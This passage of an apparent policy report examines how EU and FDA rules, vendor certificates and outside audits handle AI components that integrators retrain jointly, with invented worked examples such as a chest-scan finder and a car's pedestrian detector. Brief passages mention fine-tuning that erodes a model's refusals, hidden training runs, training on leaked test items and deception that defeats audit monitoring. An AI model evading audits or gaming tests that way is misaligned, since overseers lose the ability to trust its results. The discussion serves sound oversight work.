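If D can't make such an estimate, the Commission replaces the original compute with a fixed figure. For a model without systemic risk, that figure is 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. D's 5×10²² operations exceed a third of that, about 3.3×10²², so the same training run makes D a provider solely because of what the supplier disclosed.

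The one-third threshold compares one modification with one original model, so it doesn't settle how to divide the operations in a joint training run that changes two. If the supplier had used only 1.2×10²³ operations, the threshold would be a third of that, or 4×10²². D would be above it if all 5×10²² operations counted towards the language model, but might be below it if some counted towards the finder.

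A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document the modification and the new training data, and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of that whole model.

The Commission dates these guidelines 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown gives two different dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but describes the same threshold of 10²³ operations. The one-third figure isn't binding, and the Commission says it may revise its approach as the technology and market change, so D should check the current text before each large training run.

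### Whether compute is a sound measure of change

The Commission uses training compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. Setting the threshold as a share of the original compute treats large and small models alike, because the same additional data requires more computation in a larger model. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly and to use enough new data to justify the documentation and copyright duties. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

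It also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. According to its FAQ, the threshold is meant to spare most companies that build on existing models an excessive burden.

Compute is a poor measure of whether a certified property has survived retraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on images greatly weakened LLaMA-2's refusals. Meta had trained the original model on about 2 trillion tokens. Even if the image training had used 10 billion tokens, far more than such training usually needs, it would have used only about 0.5% of the original compute. Zong and colleagues' quick repair of LLaVA shows that repairs can be just as small. Neither the damaging training nor the repair would reach a threshold of a third of the original compute.

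The Commission uses its compute threshold to decide who must document a general-purpose model, not to measure changes in the model's behaviour. Compute suits that purpose because a company can estimate it before training starts. A rule based on behaviour would require agreement on which behaviours matter, and a company would learn its legal position only after testing the retrained model. But an integrator whose retraining uses less than one third of the original model's training compute can't assume from this that the supplier's test results still apply.

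The rule also depends on who does the training. If the supplier trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the supplier must keep its documentation up to date. If D does identical training and stays below the threshold, D has no duty to document the modified model as its provider, and the supplier's documents still describe the original. When D trains a model through a supplier's online service, the Commission decides which company made the change partly by considering who controls the parameters.

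### Agreeing changes in advance with the FDA

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The maker of an authorised device must normally file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve some changes in advance. The maker describes them in a predetermined change control plan and needs no new submission for changes that follow the approved plan.

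The FDA's guidance on plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts:

- A description of each planned modification, specific enough for the maker to test it.
- A modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
- An impact assessment, which compares the modified device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the planned changes affect each other.

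A plan can cover retraining on new data to improve accuracy, or extending the software to scanners from another manufacturer, but the device must keep its intended use. D could plan to retrain its finder on more chest scans, but not to turn it into a heart disease detector. If a retrained version fails one of the agreed tests, D can't release it under the plan.

Joint retraining could fit these rules, because D would submit a plan for the whole device and the impact assessment already covers interactions between changes. D's plan might contain the following, with invented figures:

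| Part of the plan | Entry for joint retraining |
|---|---|
| What may change | The parameters of the finder and the ranker; not their design, inputs or purpose |
| Training data | New chest scans from listed scanner models, kept separate from the test scans |
| Test of the finder | Marks at least 95% of nodules wider than 6 millimetres, and at least 90% of smaller ones |
| Test of the pair | Puts at least 98% of urgent scans in the top fifth of the list |
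| Comparison | Against both the previous version and the first authorised version |
| Release | Both models together; if any test fails, hospitals keep the old pair |

The plan includes a separate test for small nodules because marking them does little to improve the ranking score. If the plan tested only the pair, D could release a finder that had stopped marking small nodules.

The FDA was already accepting such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. In a 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the agency highlighted the maker's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The device is a precedent for approving changes in advance, but the action plan doesn't mention training several models together. The FDA might reasonably want more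 evidence for joint training, because its effects are harder to predict than those of retraining one model.

Advance plans are attractive for products that change often. Marino and Lane (2026) argue, as Zhao does, that people can't assess such products by hand quickly enough, partly because many contain dozens of models. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, they propose software that checks compliance continuously. A plan like D's is more modest, since the regulator reviews the tests and limits once and D applies them to each version.

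### What each trigger can miss

The EU and US rules use four main triggers, and joint training can change a component without setting off any of them.

| Trigger | Where it applies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new purpose | AI Act and FDA | A finder that does the same job less well |
| An effect on compliance or safety | AI Act's high-risk rules and FDA | A decline in a property that the maker doesn't test |
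| Training compute | Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models | A large change in behaviour from a short training run |
| Departure from an agreed plan | AI Act and FDA | A decline that the plan's tests don't cover |

A change of purpose is the easiest trigger to check, but joint training seldom causes one. The effect on safety is the most relevant trigger, but D can judge it only after testing the new version. An agreed plan solves this by requiring the tests every time. Of the four, a plan is the best suited to joint training, provided that it includes tests of the components.

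Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a separate pass mark for every component. If radiologists see only the ranked list and never the finder's marks, D could set all its pass marks for the list. The finder might then drop from 95% to 88% without D having to measure it, which may be acceptable while the list stays accurate. It would not be acceptable if D relied on Vendor M's old result when putting the retrained finder into a second product that does show the finder's marks.

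The gap is wider for products that aren't high-risk. Suppose a company trains a language model and an image encoder together, uses less than a third of the original compute, and sells the result as a general chatbot. It must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but the testing requirements for high-risk systems don't apply, and it doesn't count as the language model's provider. The AI Act doesn't specifically require the company to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Davis and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that the Act concentrates on the risks of general-purpose models and pays too little attention to the systems built from them.

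Vendor M's certificate has no official standing under either set of rules unless D uses it as evidence. An FAA acceptance letter for a component becomes invalid when the component changes, but neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance has an equivalent rule for a vendor's private certificate. If D bought the finder as a bare model, D also has no general duty under these rules to tell Vendor M that it has retrained the finder. Vendor M may therefore continue to list D's product as using its certified finder, unless their contract requires D to report the change.

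## What vendors, integrators and auditors need from one another

To retest its car, Integrator C needs Vendor A's baseline detector and test method, and an outside auditor needs C's training records. Published work offers few examples of such an exchange. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of AI system integration. Of those 58, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one. Their searches ended in November 2024, so these figures leave out the audit laws and agreements of 2026.

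### Where audits look and what auditors can reach

Davis and colleagues distinguish three sites where integration can fail:

- Inter-component sites lie inside one AI system. An auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format.
- System-environment sites lie between an AI system and the people and organisations around it. An auditor might study how doctors use the model's advice when deciding which patients to see first.
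- Multi-system sites join two or more AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patient records and another model uses the summaries to predict risk.

C's detector and planner fit the multi-system description best, since they came from different companies and one feeds the other. Davis and colleagues found it much harder to find audits that dealt with faults at these sites. Auditors usually examined the supplier's model and the integrator's product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

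Lack of access accounts for part of this. Nearly three quarters of the audits were internal, and only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors. The auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, left out some of its tools because they couldn't access them. The drug company AstraZeneca relied on outside suppliers for models and training data, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Fewer than 5% of the documents refer to an established standard or certification, so two auditors with the same access might ask for quite different things.

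### What the vendor supplies

Vendor A's certificate lists the version, the conditions and the permitted changes. C and the auditor also need the material supporting those entries, much as an aircraft integrator needs a software supplier's data under AC 20-148. The AI Act's general duties on component suppliers don't describe this material in enough detail, so C should specify it in its contract.

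| What Vendor A supplies | Why the others need it |
|---|---|
| The baseline detector, with its settings and a fingerprint of its file | Nobody can compare the old and new detectors without the old one |
| Conditions of validity, including the mix of test encounters | C can check whether its cars drive in similar conditions |
| Reference tests: the scoring program, the labelling rules and sample recordings | A "miss" must mean the same thing in C's tests as in Vendor A's |
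| Known failures, including those outside the certified conditions | C knows where to test first |
| Permitted modifications, and notice of planned updates | C knows before training which changes will end the certificate |

A product name isn't enough to identify the baseline version. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits to make it run faster. The copy can behave differently but usually keeps the original name. Adapters cause similar confusion, because each works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. Vendor A should therefore give a separate fingerprint for every form of the detector it sells.

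### What the integrator supplies

C has information that Vendor A and the auditor can't get anywhere else:

- Training records. For every stage, these list which parameters C allowed to change, what the loss rewarded and which recordings C used. C has to keep them as it goes along, because nobody can repeat a large training run exactly. Tiny differences in how the processors carry out the calculations build up over millions of steps, so a second run produces different parameters.
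- Both versions of each model. Training overwrites the parameters, so C must save a copy before it starts.
- Intermediate outputs. If C records the detector's list of pedestrians while the car drives, the auditor can find misses that did no harm because lidar found the person.
- A list of every product that uses the models, and of which versions belong together. An audit of C's best-known car shows little about a cheaper one with a different pair of models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this mistake "portfolio blindness".
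- Incident reports. Vendor A needs them because other customers' cars may have the same fault, and the auditor needs them to compare failures on the road with the test results.

C only has to send each party the information that party needs. Vendor A can investigate a missed pedestrian from the images and the detector's output, without seeing Vendor B's planner. The information must also be current. Marino and Lane warn that out-of-date information can lead to a wrong finding of compliance, for example if an assessor approves a version that C has already replaced.

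### What the auditor needs

The auditor should be able to run the car with its models from before and after joint training, on inputs that the auditor chooses. The auditor can then also test mixed pairs, such as the old detector with the new planner. If that pair fails in about 30 in 1,000 encounters, while the two old models together and the two new models together each fail in 1 in 1,000, the new planner has adapted to the new detector, and the integrator must never update one without the other.

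Access is of little use if C can ignore the findings, so the auditor also needs authority to demand a retest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. If they receive a failing grade, the company must stop the work and any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, it must also withdraw the affected releases. These audits test what people understand rather than how a model behaves, but C's contract with its auditor could similarly bar C from releasing an update while a retest is outstanding.

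C might also refuse an auditor's request for access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. They also say the auditor's fee should not depend on the result. An auditor who hopes for more work from C would still have a reason to be lenient, so they suggest looking for ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the company being audited.

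### Models behind a remote service

Some integrators never receive a model's file. They send requests to the supplier's servers, so they can't fingerprint the model or save the baseline version. The supplier can also change the model without telling them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no way to go back to the earlier version and no public list of changes.

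The usual remedy is version pinning, in which the integrator specifies one exact version in every request. It works only while the supplier keeps that version running and unchanged. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that enforcing the pin requires either a local copy or a neutral registry that the supplier can't alter, and an integrator that uses a remote service normally has neither.

The integrator can also send a fixed set of test questions every day and watch for changes in the answers. If an update alters the answers to 1% of ordinary requests, a random set of 300 questions will include at least one altered answer 95% of the time. Detecting a change that affects only 1 request in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions. Both figures assume that an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same question. If its answers vary, the integrator has to ask each question several times.

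A contract can require a vendor to give notice of changes and to keep the old version available for a period. Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. According to Davis and colleagues, this disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. A notice period would have given Belo time to test a replacement, but the replacement could still have behaved differently from Claude.

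### What signatures and parts lists can prove

When Vendor A does hand over its file, it can digitally sign the file. The signature lets C confirm that the file came from Vendor A and hasn't been altered since, but it doesn't show how Vendor A trained the detector. In ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and check that the result is identical, but this doesn't work for a trained model because a second training run gives different parameters. An attacker who controls the training computers could also produce a harmful model with a valid signature.

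A bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a product. Cesarano and Monperrus object that existing ones describe each item separately and don't show how the items depend on each other. For C, the most important fact is that the new detector and planner belong together. The researchers suggest borrowing ordinary software's "lockfile", which records the exact version of every part in a working combination. C could write a lockfile for its car now and use it for the car's version check.

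### Secrets, leaked tests and liability

Vendor A may not want to share its parameters or training data, since a competitor could copy them. Auditors can instead test the detector in a secure facility, where they run their own tests but can't take the file away, and Vendor A can't see the test recordings. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this kind of testing, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The auditor must still confirm that the file in the facility has the same fingerprint as the one in the car. Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets shouldn't prevent audits, because medical device makers have them too and regulators in a joint audit programme still get full access.

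Vendor A could instead sign a statement about its training data without revealing it, for example that the data included none of C's test recordings. According to Marino and Lane, checking such statements remotely is an open problem. Until someone solves it, C has to rely on Vendor A's word and on a contractual penalty if the statement is false.

Reference tests create the opposite problem, because C might train on them, even by accident. Vendor A can give C the scoring program and some sample recordings, but give the final test recordings only to the auditor. Tests run through a remote service are harder to protect, since the supplier receives every question. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive made-up items among the questions, so that auditors can later check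 whether a model has learned them. If a model reproduces one, the test has leaked, though a test may have leaked even if the model reproduces none of them.

Known failures are probably the hardest item to obtain. If a vendor admits in writing that its detector misses people with umbrellas, an injured person can more easily show that the vendor knew. C's contract can require Vendor A to report failures promptly, limit how C uses the reports and settle who pays for retests, but it can't stop an injured pedestrian from suing either company. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. This would help the auditor, but Vendor A would still have a reason to withhold known failures.

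### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same car can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. C isn't such a company, but the levels help in working out what an auditor could learn about C's joint training.

| Level | Typical access | What it could reveal about joint training | What it could miss |
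|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks or months | Requests to several versions of a model; the company's own account of its training | A worse miss rate, if C provides both versions and the test covers it | A training stage that C doesn't mention |
| AAL-2, several months or more | Samples of training and test logs; staff interviews; deeper access to the models | Test results that C picked because they looked good; a car whose model differs from the tested one | A training run outside the sampled logs |
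| AAL-3, several years | All models, data and logs; continuous monitoring | A new training run while it is happening | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, continuous | Records that show any tampering; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections | Even a fairly small hidden training run | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level describes how well the auditor knows the product, not how safe the product is. An auditor at AAL-3 could be very confident that C's detector is poor.

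At AAL-3, an auditor might confirm that the company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed amount of computation. This check could miss joint training, which can change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the original computation. The auditor should also compare file fingerprints, which reveal a change of any size. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate at this level to lose its status automatically after an important change, so the contract should define any change to C's parameters as important.

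In January 2026 the paper's contributors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. Many of them work for organisations that test or insure AI, which gives them expertise but also an interest in a larger market for audits.

Cost limits how often C can use these levels. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. If C released weekly updates and paid for an AAL-1 audit of each, it would spend at least $15.6 million a year. Marino and Lane cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost. C can save money by running the agreed tests automatically on every version and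 paying for a full audit only after a joint training run, a serious incident or a failed test. The auditor should control the automatic tests, because C could otherwise weaken them between audits.

### What companies, auditors and insurers do now

Outside audits of AI companies are becoming more common, but most don't examine individual components. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that these certificates show that a company has management processes, not whether a particular model still refuses harmful requests. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for the independence and access of outside evaluators. It covers access to systems, data and documents, but not to the development process, the code or the staff. An auditor with only this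 access might never see how a company had trained its models together.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the agreement for not defining who may carry out the audits or what counts as independence. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, but the criticism is fair, since two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

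Some US states are starting to fill this gap. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of the developers of the most capable models and sets rules on access and publication. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered ones from offering audits, and Virginia is studying a licensing system. The Illinois requirement doesn't cover an integrator like C, and an annual audit could come many months after a joint training run.

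Accountants and insurers have begun to offer more frequent checks. AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that underwrites AI risks, have combined a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A product updated weekly would still go through about 13 versions between tests. AIUC has also proposed an underwriting standard under which insurers could give better terms to businesses that choose audited models. An insurer that does this should ask whether the customer has trained the model further, because the audit would then have covered a different version.

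### An audit record for C's car

Suppose C has trained both models together and hired an outside auditor. The completed record might look like this, with invented figures.

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Product | Car software 7.1, with detector 4.2-C1 and planner 2.0-C1. Fingerprints match the files in the test cars |
| Change | C trained all the parameters of both models on a driving loss with no term for missed pedestrians. The path checker stayed outside the training |
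| Vendors' certificates | Neither covers the new versions. The auditor reused the vendors' requirements and test methods |
| Access | Old and new versions, training logs, detector output and staff interviews; roughly AAL-2. The auditor relied on C's statement that it did no other training |
| Detector's misses | 1 miss in 6,300 new encounters in certified conditions; the test plan allowed 2. Supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence |
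| Comparison with the baseline | The old detector missed 3 of the same 6,300, but found the person the new one missed |
| Wheelchair users | 6 encounters and no misses, which supports only a miss rate below about 39% |
| Frozen image | The detector reported "unknown" in all 500 trials, but the planner failed to slow down in 40. C added a fixed rule, outside both models, that slows the car. In the retest the car slowed down in all 500 |
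| Whole car | No failures in 1,500 simulated encounters after C added the rule. Supports at most 2 failures in 1,000 in the simulator |
| Mixed versions | With the old detector, the new planner failed in 31 of 1,000 simulated encounters |
| Decision | Accepted for 50 test cars with safety drivers, in daylight at up to 50 km/h. Not accepted for customers' cars |
| Conditions during the trial | The cars reject mixed versions. C reports every missed pedestrian to the auditor and Vendor A within two days, and stops the trial if the detector misses 4 people in the first 1,000 encounters |
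| Conditions for sale | The detector finds every wheelchair user in 2,995 new encounters. Track tests confirm the simulator's results. C assesses the update under UN Regulation 156 |
| Ends if | Anyone changes either model, the path checker or the new rule; or after six months |

The auditor refused to accept the software for customers' cars because of the result for wheelchair users, who are so rare that a detector missing 39% of them could easily pass the main test. The trial is safer because a driver can brake for someone the car has missed. Stopping the trial at four misses is reasonable, since a detector exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would miss four or more people in 1,000 encounters only about 2% of the time.
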